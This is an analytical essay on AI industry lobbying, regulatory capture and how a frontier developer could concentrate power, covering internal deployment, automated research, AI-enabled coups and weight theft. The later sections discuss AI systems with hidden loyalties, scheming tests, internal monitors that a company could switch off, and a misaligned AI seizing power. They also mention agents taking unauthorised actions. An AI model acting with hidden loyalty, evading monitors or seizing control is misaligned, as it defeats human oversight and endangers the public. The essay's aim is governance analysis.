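Leading the Future's most expensive single campaign opposed Alex Bores's 2026 run for Congress in Manhattan. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier developers. Leading the Future's win rate doesn't include this campaign because the group spent the money against a candidate.

Spending against Bores was about $8 million by every count, but estimates of the spending in his favour vary more. NDTV Profit and Stan both say Public First spent about $15 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives $19 million, but includes other groups that favour AI safety. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, 42% of everything they spent on primaries.

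Bores, a legislator who had regulated the AI industry, came second to Micah Lasher in the Democratic primary on 23 June. The evidence that $8 million from the industry caused his defeat is poor. Lasher was already the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, contributed $10 million to help him. Bores's supporters in the AI world also spent about twice as much as his opponents there. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), one commentator took Leading the Future's failure to celebrate as a sign that it knew it had not caused the defeat.

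Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI policies as Bores, so if Leading the Future wanted one fewer vote for regulation, it failed. He also told both sides he would not take direction from either. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the networks were partly sending a signal to other politicians. A legislator in another state who is thinking of writing an AI law might decide it isn't worth the risk of facing an $8 million campaign.

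Such a threat can influence many more politicians than the group could afford to attack. Stan reports that Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election, enough for two more campaigns of the same size. The threat therefore works best if legislators think they might be next, and it weakens as more of them defy it and win. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won a seat in the state Senate after openly criticising AI super PACs and resisting White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

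The campaign also lost support from some of its funders. According to NDTV Profit, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October he would not give again. That month, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What the money could buy

Politicians don't always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed. The advertisements often have little to do with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that praised the congressional candidate Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China. He won his nomination, but that hardly gives him a mandate on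 AI policy, and few of his voters will feel that he broke a promise if he later votes as the industry wants.

Donors may also gain access to lawmakers, which is more useful for stopping a law than for passing one. A federal law must pass the House and Senate and survive a possible veto. Most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can block a bill even if a large majority of the country supports it. Public First would therefore need to persuade far more people than Leading the Future to get its way on federal safety rules.

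Besides blocking laws, Leading the Future wants Congress to pass a national standard that would override state rules. Public First's allies could block that too. If neither side succeeds, the laws of California, New York and Illinois stay in force.

Stigler's theory suggests that industry influence is strongest when the public isn't paying attention. Earlier in 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked 29th among 39 issues that mattered to voters, according to Rogelberg. In November, an NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The two polls asked different questions, but the change is large enough to make politicians cautious about siding with the industry. The Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that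 many of them have promised to investigate AI companies, but that it is still unclear what legislation they will pursue. Detailed rules are usually written months after an election, when lobbyists are still active but voters are paying less attention.

Anthropic's role deserves the same scrutiny as Brockman's. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action, the non-profit in the Public First network, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge notes that Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, and that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending the company's donations on elections. This restriction limits Anthropic's influence less than it might seem to, because if the group uses Anthropic's money for research and advertising that it would have paid for anyway, it has more of its other donors'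 money left for candidates.

### Whether safety warnings serve the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI spent much of September 2026 warning that AI could become catastrophically dangerous. Experts and analysts quoted in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, said the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Both companies were preparing to sell shares at the time. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of human extinction distracts from harms that already exist, such as the use of AI in war.

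Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, is more worried about competition. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". The article cites an estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed American ones. Many of the open models are Chinese and cost much less to use. Strict rules on releasing model weights could remove these competitors without much affecting companies that keep their weights private. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American developers began to call for a slowdown just as this competition grew. Neither she nor von Thun accuses the developers of inventing the danger, and von Thun believes many of their views are "very genuinely held".

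*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers the more cynical version of the charge. It cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. It also mentions Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Hinton is less independent than Alexander suggests, because he worked at Google until 2023, but he resigned to give his warnings. The third winner, Yann LeCun, says he isn't worried, but he runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so his financial interests are as much a reason for suspicion as Amodei's.

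Alexander also argues that the founders were worried about the risks of AI before they had anything to sell. In 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry, Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence could destroy humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he feared an arms race between developers and hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to work on policy. Hedley suggested that AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley says Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win. Amodei's 2026 plan for pacing AI development resembles Hedley's proposal, so he probably didn't invent it to help Anthropic sell shares.

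This is strong evidence that Amodei's fears are sincere, though it tells us little about other executives. It also doesn't answer von Thun's argument. The researchers in the survey were asked about the danger, and someone can believe in the danger while thinking that a particular law would mainly protect large companies. A sincere executive can also unknowingly prefer the safety rules that cost his own company least.

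### Why a self-interested warning can still be true

A company's warning is evidence of danger only if the company would be less likely to give it when there was no danger. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous, and that the developer would warn about a real danger 90% of the time. If it would give a false warning only 10% of the time, then hearing a warning should raise the legislator's estimate to 79%:

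(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79

Now suppose the developer profits so much from warnings that it would give one 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real. The warning is then no evidence either way, and the legislator's estimate should stay at 30% rather than fall to zero. A critic who proves that the company had a selfish motive has removed one piece of evidence for the danger but added none against it. The legislator has to look for evidence elsewhere, for example from independent researchers or in what the models have already done.

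The dispute over open-weight models shows that a real danger and a commercial motive can coincide. People can alter an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and they share the altered versions online. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that the possible harm outweighs the benefit to security researchers. American developers would also gain customers if governments restricted open-weight models. Because a restriction could be both justified and profitable for these developers, legislators would have to judge it by how much harm it prevents and whether a narrower rule would prevent as much.

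Shoker's argument about distraction is partly right, because warnings about extinction do take attention away from the use of AI in war. But Amodei's September essay relied heavily on the attack on Hugging Face, a present harm that was embarrassing for the industry.

### Telling capture from sound advice

A useful test is whether a company supports rules that would cost it more than they would cost its rivals. Many rules instead weigh more heavily on smaller companies, relative to revenue, because compliance has a fixed cost. If every developer had to pay $20 million a year for audits, a company with $40 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while one with $200 million would spend 10%. A large developer that wants the audits but opposes an exemption for small companies may be trying to keep them out of the market. Anthropic's proposal to slow only the most advanced models does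 better on this test.

Whether a company sacrifices anything by supporting a law depends on what it already does. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, because this forces competitors to spend money while costing the large companies nothing. Anthropic already publishes a safety policy and allows outside evaluations, so its support for laws that require these things is weak evidence of sacrifice. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic supported a rule that took away its power to weaken its own policy, or if Meta supported strict limits on open-weight models while it still released them.

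A rule's cost to each company doesn't show whether the rule is good. A law on protecting model weights would be most expensive for the developer with the worst security, and that developer ought to pay. A company might also support a costly rule because it expects the rule to fail, so what it does in private is worth checking. In 2024, Anthropic gave tentative support to an amended version of SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor then vetoed. To tell whether Anthropic had improved or weakened the bill, an outsider would need to compare the amendments it requested with what independent experts advised at the time.

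Another test of motive is whether the calls for a slowdown persist. If they are mainly a response to Chinese competition, they should fade when it does, but if they are a response to dangerous capabilities, they should continue even when American companies are far ahead and have the most to lose by stopping. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had asked for regulation for several years. That supports the second explanation, although the laws it asked for were less demanding than a limit on its own pace.

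Legislators can apply these tests only if they can see what companies ask for and can consult someone other than the companies. Wei and colleagues recommend stronger transparency and ethics rules, more access for civil society, independent funding for AI research, and more technical experts in government. Campaign Legal Center wants fuller disclosure of political donations and stricter enforcement of the rule that super PACs act independently of candidates. It also wants to end unlimited election spending by companies and billionaires, which would require overturning the legal framework that followed the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*. Paying for government experts is easier. The United States already has a small agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that evaluates some companies' models. If it had a legal right to examine every frontier model and enough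 staff, paid well enough that they didn't leave to work for the companies, Congress would no longer have to rely on developers to learn how dangerous their models were.

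## How AI could concentrate power in a developer's hands

A company that lobbies officials or pays for election campaigns still needs politicians to act for it, and voters can remove those politicians. Concentration of power, in which a few people or organizations gain economic, political or coercive power beyond the reach of ordinary checks, would make a developer less dependent on politicians. In the mildest case, a developer might only dominate its market. It might also become so important that a government no longer dared to enforce the law against it, even while courts and elections continued. At worst, its leaders might use AI to seize control of a state.

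Evidence that a developer is heading for market dominance does not show that it will take over a country. As Sienicki and Sienicki argue, anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated influence has to explain how that influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. Competitors and antitrust authorities normally limit market dominance, while courts, regulators and voters limit political influence. The last obstacle to a seizure of power is often that soldiers and officials refuse to take part.

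### Market dominance

AI favours large companies partly because a model is expensive to train but cheap to run. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from Apollo Research, cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and only a few cents per query to run. To recover the training cost, a company that answered 10 billion queries would have to add 0.4 cents to the price of each, while one that answered 100 million would have to add 40 cents.

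Computing power is also concentrated in a few companies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes a 2023 analysis which found that almost every start-up and AI laboratory depended on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing and for reaching customers. OpenAI needed Microsoft's support to build ChatGPT. The companies that rent computing power to AI developers therefore hold some of the market power in AI.

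User data may add to a leading company's advantage. A company with many users sees more of what people ask for and where its model fails. It can use this information to improve the model, which attracts more users. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists data alongside computing, cloud services, software and distribution as sources of power for a few companies.

So far, these advantages have not produced a single dominant developer. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the leading companies had similar scores on the Arena ranking in March 2026. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Under the standard formula for such scores, users would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's only about 53% of the time. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had 1,424 points, which means users would prefer its model to Anthropic's about 39%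 of the time. The ranking has favoured companies that test many versions in private, so small differences between the scores mean little.

The leader also changes. OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely considered the best model in 2023, but by March 2026 OpenAI was fourth on this list. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes an old Anthropic pitch to investors, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The March scores show no sign of this yet.

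Open-weight models, which Mozilla estimates are only about four months behind, also limit what a leader can charge. However, Stanford HAI found that the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. People who run open-weight models also need computers, and many will rent them from the same few cloud companies.

Even a close competitor may not help the people an AI system affects. A worker whose employer monitors staff with AI, for example, can't switch to a different supplier. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* therefore argues that, as well as an alternative product on the market, people need to be able to understand a decision, negotiate the conditions, change providers or have someone review the result.

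### When a government needs the company

A developer could gain political power without planning to. Stix and colleagues describe how governments could come to depend on a company's AI for intelligence analysis, cyber operations or military planning. If no other supplier could do the work, officials would hesitate to punish the company for breaking the law. The company might also advise governments through AI systems whose conclusions officials couldn't check.

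The company and the government may also strengthen each other. An anonymous specialist quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* imagines the three largest private AI companies collecting a critical mass of data and selling it to a government that uses it for surveillance. Neither side would then have much reason to restrain the other. Another specialist cites the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, as proof that centralisation has already happened. That share is good evidence of wealth but weaker evidence of power over government, since a company worth trillions of dollars can still lose in court. Stronger evidence would be a government that wanted to enforce a law against a developer but decided the consequences would be too damaging.

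The American government's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons suggests that this point is some way off. The government could punish the company without losing much because other suppliers had models of similar quality. It would have lost much more if Anthropic had been years ahead of everyone else.

### How a lead could grow in secret

Stix and colleagues explain how a developer might get that far ahead. Their argument concerns internal deployment and has four steps.

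First, the company uses AI to do AI research. Skilled researchers are its scarcest and most expensive workers, so a system that could do their jobs would be worth more to it than almost any other product. The company could run thousands or millions of copies at once.

Second, the company's lead widens as its automated researchers build a better model, which replaces them and builds the next one. Stix and colleagues illustrate the possible effect with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. They start from an estimate that efficiency triples every year and suppose that automation raises this to a factor of nine. Since nine is three times three, the company would make two years' normal progress in one. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but because the gains compound, the rate only doubles.

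A company that sells access to its best model also helps its competitors, which can use the model in their own research or train on its output. If the company expects to gain more from using the model to automate research than from selling access, it may keep the model for internal use and release only weaker ones, or none.

Fourth, outsiders can't see the gap. Governments can notice a new data centre, but the gains in this argument come from better software running on computers the company already has. Customers and independent researchers can't test a model they don't know exists. Regulators and labour unions would also struggle to restrain a company that made decisions faster than they could and needed few human workers.

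The calculation does not fully support the second step. Suppose a rival is four months behind and automates its research at the same level as the leader did. During those four months, the leader's advantage in efficiency grows from a factor of about 1.4 to about 2.1. The rival then speeds up as well, so it remains four months behind even though the gap in capability has grown. For the gap in time to grow, something would have to prevent the rival from following the same path. For instance, the leader might use its profits to buy up scarce chips, or stop releasing models that the rival had been learning from.

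Amadori and colleagues describe, as one of the main disagreements, whether a gap of a few months matters. Supporters of what they call the dominance doctrine expect automated research to make any gap grow ever faster, until the leader can easily neutralise its opponents' defences. One supporter, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive. Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of the work people do, and possibly to concentrate wealth, but not to produce technology that lets one actor prevail over all others. The dominance doctrine has the stronger case if AI greatly speeds up research, which companies can now start to measure.

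### Testing the argument against 2026

There is good evidence for the first step. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). Claude leads when it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, doing large parts of a task under close direction. It does not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August.

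Anthropic's method for measuring how automated its work is leaves room for error. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated they were. If Claude overestimates its own contribution, the copy doing the rating may do the same.

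The figure also doesn't mean that Anthropic works 26% faster. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p at 0.26, this factor can't exceed 1.35, even if Claude's share of the work took no time. The formula assumes that the index measures shares of working time and that the rest of the work takes as long as before. Claude also helps with most of that remaining work, so the true speed-up could be larger. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck.

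Anthropic has also said that it found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, which is the acceleration Stix and colleagues assumed in their example. This is the best available evidence against a rapidly widening lead, although it comes from a company with an interest in appearing to be in control. A smaller acceleration could still matter, since a company that moved 50% faster would finish a year's work in eight months. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the company's argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated.

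The evidence on whether developers keep their best systems for internal use is mixed. Developers have long used models internally before releasing them. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release, and that an Anthropic employee claimed the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT was released. In 2026, a model that OpenAI used only internally carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. But a developer such as Anthropic, which depends on sales of its newest models, would lose most of its income if it stopped releasing them. It could keep its best models to itself for long only if investors funded it or its AI earned money in some other way, such as by designing drugs.

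A developer that cancels a release because a model is dangerous may keep using the model for its own research. Cancelling the release would make the public safer from that model, but could unintentionally widen the gap between what the company can do and what the public knows it can do. A rule meant to slow AI development therefore has to cover internal use as well as releases.

The fourth step, that outsiders can't see the gap, is largely true. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that outsiders' information about automated AI research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It concluded that an extreme acceleration might be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. There is also a limit to what anyone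 can infer from the close scores in March, because the Arena ranks only the models that companies submit.

### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove some of the obstacles that have stopped small groups from taking over countries. Even so, a developer with far better AI than anyone else might not be able to take over a country.

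Their argument begins with the fact that a takeover needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to carry out orders, and technicians have to keep communications and electricity running. Many attempts have failed because some of these people refused. In August 1991, for example, hardliners trying to seize power in the Soviet Union ordered an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but the unit refused.

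AI workers could make such refusals matter less. In a hypothetical plot that fails if anyone involved refuses or reports it, each person might have a 2% chance of doing so. With 200 people, there is only about a 2% chance that none of them does. If AI systems replaced all but five of them, that chance would rise to about 90%. The real numbers would differ because conspirators choose people they trust and people influence one another, but a plot is generally less likely to be exposed when fewer people know about it.

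AI could help someone seize power only if it obeyed them. If an army replaced its soldiers with systems that would refuse an unlawful order, a coup could become harder. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI systems may instead be loyal to one person. The loyalty could be open, as when a president orders officials to use systems that answer only to the president. It could also be hidden, so that a system appeared to serve the institution that used it while serving someone else. Hidden loyalty is particularly relevant to developers because they build the systems that governments and armies might come to rely on.

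The other concern in this argument is that only a few people may have access to the most capable systems. Those people could plan and act with help nobody else had, and others might not know what to defend against.

### Executives as insider threats

Companies usually think of an insider threat as a junior employee who steals secrets or sabotages a project, and they give senior managers the power to stop it. This doesn't work if the threat is a senior manager, because a chief executive, for example, may be able to grant exceptions, reassign the security team or decide what the logs record.

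Stix and colleagues describe an executive who, with a few trusted researchers, has unrestricted access to the company's next model. The executive might begin with legitimate company business and gradually turn to personal goals. Corporate wrongdoing normally requires employees, who leave messages and documents behind. An executive who gave the same work to AI would have fewer potential witnesses.

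The safeguards on public models may not apply inside a company. In their research, developers use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Some employees may also be able to change a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. In early 2025, users found that the system prompt of xAI's Grok 3 contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and an xAI engineer seemingly confirmed this. The case shows that someone inside a developer can tilt a widely used product in its owner's favour with a single sentence, though it does not show that Musk asked for the instruction. Users could discover this instruction because Grok was a public product.

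Good security can make this problem worse. When only a handful of people have access to a dangerous model, it is harder to steal, but fewer colleagues can notice if one of them misuses it. Stix and colleagues mention that a chief executive might have access to a model before even the board does.

### Why a company might not be able to seize power

AI companies have no armies, and they depend on states. Their data centres stand on some government's territory and use its electricity grid, and the police can arrest their executives. A company couldn't hold a capital city with software alone. It would need either its own robots and weapons, which would take years to build and be hard to hide, or control of a state's weapons. Whether it could gain that control depends on how far governments let AI run military systems. An army would be much harder to take over if it kept people in charge of its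 weapons and bought AI from several suppliers.

Close rivals are another protection. A developer four months ahead would face opponents with AI almost as good as its own, and governments could use a competitor's models to look for signs of a plot. This protection would disappear if automated research turned a short lead into a very large gap in capability. Governments would also need access to the rival models in advance.

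Plotters would also have to trust their AI. A commenter in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that people using AI to seize power could not easily use other people to control the AI, so a misaligned system could take power for itself. This risk ought to deter a careful plotter, but an overconfident one might go ahead anyway, which would increase the danger from the AI as well as from the person.

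Governments may be more likely than companies to misuse AI in this way, because they seem to have the better opportunity. A head of government already commands soldiers, police and intelligence agencies, and can claim legal authority for replacing their staff with AI. In the dispute between Anthropic and the US government, the company refused to help with mass domestic surveillance. Developers still belong in the threat model, because a leader who wanted loyal AI systems would probably need a developer to supply them. The developer's executives could refuse, as Anthropic's did over surveillance, or they could agree in return for contracts and protection from regulators.

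An outright coup by an AI company looks unlikely with anything like the systems of 2026, and nobody can reliably estimate its probability with much stronger ones. A developer needs fewer new capabilities, and no army of its own, to help a government escape the checks on its power.

### Checks on a developer's leaders

Stix and colleagues recommend that developers extend their frontier safety policies to internal deployment. Before employees use a model, developers would test it for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. Developers would also set rules on who may use their most advanced systems and for what. One new internal body would decide on internal deployments and another would monitor them. Developers would tell selected government agencies what their internal systems can do, and plan with governments for emergencies.

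Developers have adopted parts of this. OpenAI's policy already covers its most dangerous models before release, and the company paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra in August. On Anthropic's main internal platform, an automated monitor checks every action an agent proposes before the agent can carry it out. Raj reports that the monitor blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and sends about 50 to people. There is much less public evidence that companies have created separate oversight bodies or made joint emergency plans.

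These measures mainly protect a company from its AI agents and its ordinary employees. An oversight body can't do much to restrain the chief executive who appoints its members, and neither can a monitor that the company can switch off. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a model's release, but leaders could misuse a model internally without releasing it. Anthropic's founders hold a majority in most shareholder votes, which makes an independent check on them more important.

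Outside evaluators could audit models for hidden loyalty, but they would have to examine whose interests a model served, including when those interests differed from those of the company, its customers and the public. Apollo's work at OpenAI is about whether models might secretly act against their developer's intentions. A model loyal to the chief executive could pass such a test, because it would be doing what the person in charge of the developer intended.

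Better statistics would help outsiders see when a developer's lead is growing. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking the share of a developer's research spending that goes to capital rather than labour, whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and whether people can still oversee the work. Anthropic has begun to publish similar figures, including an estimate that 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety, though safety research often needs less computing power than training does. The figures would be more useful if every developer published them using the same method and had someone other than its own model do the rating.

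The law gives governments some information about internal deployment, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found gaps in every framework it examined in January. California's SB 53 covers dangerous internal use, but it leaves the key term "extensively" undefined and calls for quarterly summaries but not the test data behind them. The EU's AI Act can apply to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but the company decides whether a change is large enough to require a new assessment, which is a serious weakness when developers may alter a system continuously and never release a finished version. A proposed federal law would let regulators request code and model weights, but they could enforce it only when a company released a system externally. Nuclear regulators, by comparison, have inspectors on site with immediate access to monitoring data.

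The AI itself could also act as a check. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how it wants the model to behave, Anthropic instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude's role is then somewhat like that of a soldier who refuses an order. But Anthropic could train another model without this rule, and a helpful-only version would comply anyway. Outsiders could rely on the refusal only if they knew which versions the company's leaders were using. To find out, an evaluator would need records of how the leaders used the models, and the leaders must not be able to delete those records.

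## How developer risk compares with external threats

Checks on a developer's leaders would do nothing to stop a terrorist or a foreign spy. Many people who work on national security consider these outsiders the greater danger.

### The case for putting outsiders first

A developer would lose money and customers in a disaster, so even a careless company has some reason to prevent one, while a terrorist wants one to happen. If one company's safeguards stop him, he can try another company's model or wait for a more capable one. There are also many more potential attackers than frontier developers, and only one attacker has to succeed to cause a disaster.

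Evidence that AI helps such people is growing. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such test results are weaker evidence than a real attack would be. For cyberattacks, there is evidence that criminals and groups linked to states have used AI, though much of it comes from the AI companies' own investigations.

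Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them or cut them off. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, reports in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that anyone who had GPT-4's weights and knew its basic design could have run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), without paying to train it. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. An attacker could, for example, bribe an employee, place a spy among job applicants, or use a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device. Eight of the methods are probably feasible only for the most capable attackers, mainly states. Attackers have breached American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, so a young company can hardly assume it will keep them out.

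RAND's estimates are experts' judgments about an average technology company with basic security, so they don't measure how well any frontier developer protects itself. RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The leaks, of models made by Meta and Mistral, apparently began with people who had legitimate access, not with spies. But national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they know about have never become public, so a lack of known thefts is only weakly reassuring.

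A hostile state that led the world in AI could be worse than a careless domestic company, which courts, journalists and voters can still restrain. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that superintelligence could give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. That state might, for example, learn to track its rivals' missile submarines or build defences that stopped its rivals from striking back. At home, it could use AI surveillance to make a totalitarian government almost impossible to overthrow.

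Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang identify three threats: rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI systems. To deter states from seeking an AI monopoly, they propose that rivals sabotage any such attempt through covert cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. Governments would also keep AI chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. Developers appear mainly as companies that governments should protect and encourage to be careful. This may partly reflect the writers' experience, since Schmidt used to run Google and Wang was then running Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor.

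Under their plan, a state would gain little from racing, because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. But the plan could fail dangerously. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the work people do), points out that AI might fix so many flaws in a developer's software that cyber sabotage would stop working. A rival could then enforce the plan only by threatening to fire missiles at a data centre, which might lead to nuclear war.

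### Governments that put security first

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In each case, somebody uses AI to do harm. The government also gave the institute a new team to study criminal misuse and, on the same day, announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow.

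Some critics saw the renaming as a substantive change. AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* connects it with the spread of frontier models into defence work, where the models' own security flaws could endanger the country. But TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's later reports of unauthorised actions by AI agents support his assurance. A ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) also acknowledged that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. However, neither category includes the risk that a company will shorten its tests to beat a competitor.

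The Trump administration's main concern has been competition with China. Its 2025 AI Action Plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The plan calls for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws and building data centres faster. Several of the president's advisers doubted that AGI was close, so their policy did not depend on the fears in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They wanted the world to run on American technology and saw rules for American developers mostly as a handicap. Since then, the administration has negotiated the voluntary White House accord on oversight and agreed to hold talks with China about AI.

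### The race with China

The argument that competition from China means American developers must not slow down assumes that China is trying to build the most powerful AI first, that it could win if American companies slowed down, and that its victory would be worse than the accidents racing would cause. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that people usually debate only whether there is a race and take the other assumptions for granted.

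The last claim matters most for developer risk. Suppose that racing raises an American company's chance of being first from 60% to 80%, but also raises the chance that the winner causes a disaster from 10% to 25%. Let a safe American victory be worth 1, a disaster 0, and a safe Chinese victory v. The expected values are:

without racing: 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4v) = 0.54 + 0.36v

with racing: 0.75 × (0.8 + 0.2v) = 0.60 + 0.15v

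With these invented numbers, racing is better only if v is below about 0.29. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be bad but still half as good as an American one should therefore want to slow down, while someone who thinks it would be almost as bad as a disaster should want to race.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a University of Cambridge professor who studies the governance of frontier AI, disputes the first claim. In his article for The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he argues that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI at all. Transformer, whose writer and editor worked with him on a paper about the subject, gives more evidence. China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI and concentrates on spreading existing uses of AI through the economy. The government has not tried to pool the country's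 computing power, as a serious state project would require. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

This is good evidence about China's declared priorities, but a secret programme would not appear in a published plan. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and a Chinese company could reach it without a national project. China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, also includes a promise to explore ways of developing "general artificial intelligence". In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledges the danger of a decisive lead, granting that AI might one day let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

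He calls the race story a "dangerous fiction" because believing it could make it true. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai where a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the American plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Writers in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, add that competition in AI has no finish line and that knowledge about AI leaks quickly. If so, a lead is worth less than racers assume, but a developer's secrets are also harder to protect.

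AI companies have often cited competition with China when asking for things they wanted anyway. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would also weaken its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling them. Having a commercial interest doesn't make either company wrong, but they can't both be right about how to win, so legislators need evidence from someone who doesn't profit from the answer.

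Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, American developers still need to protect their weights, because a state that doesn't want to pay for a race has more reason to steal them.

### What 272 experts thought

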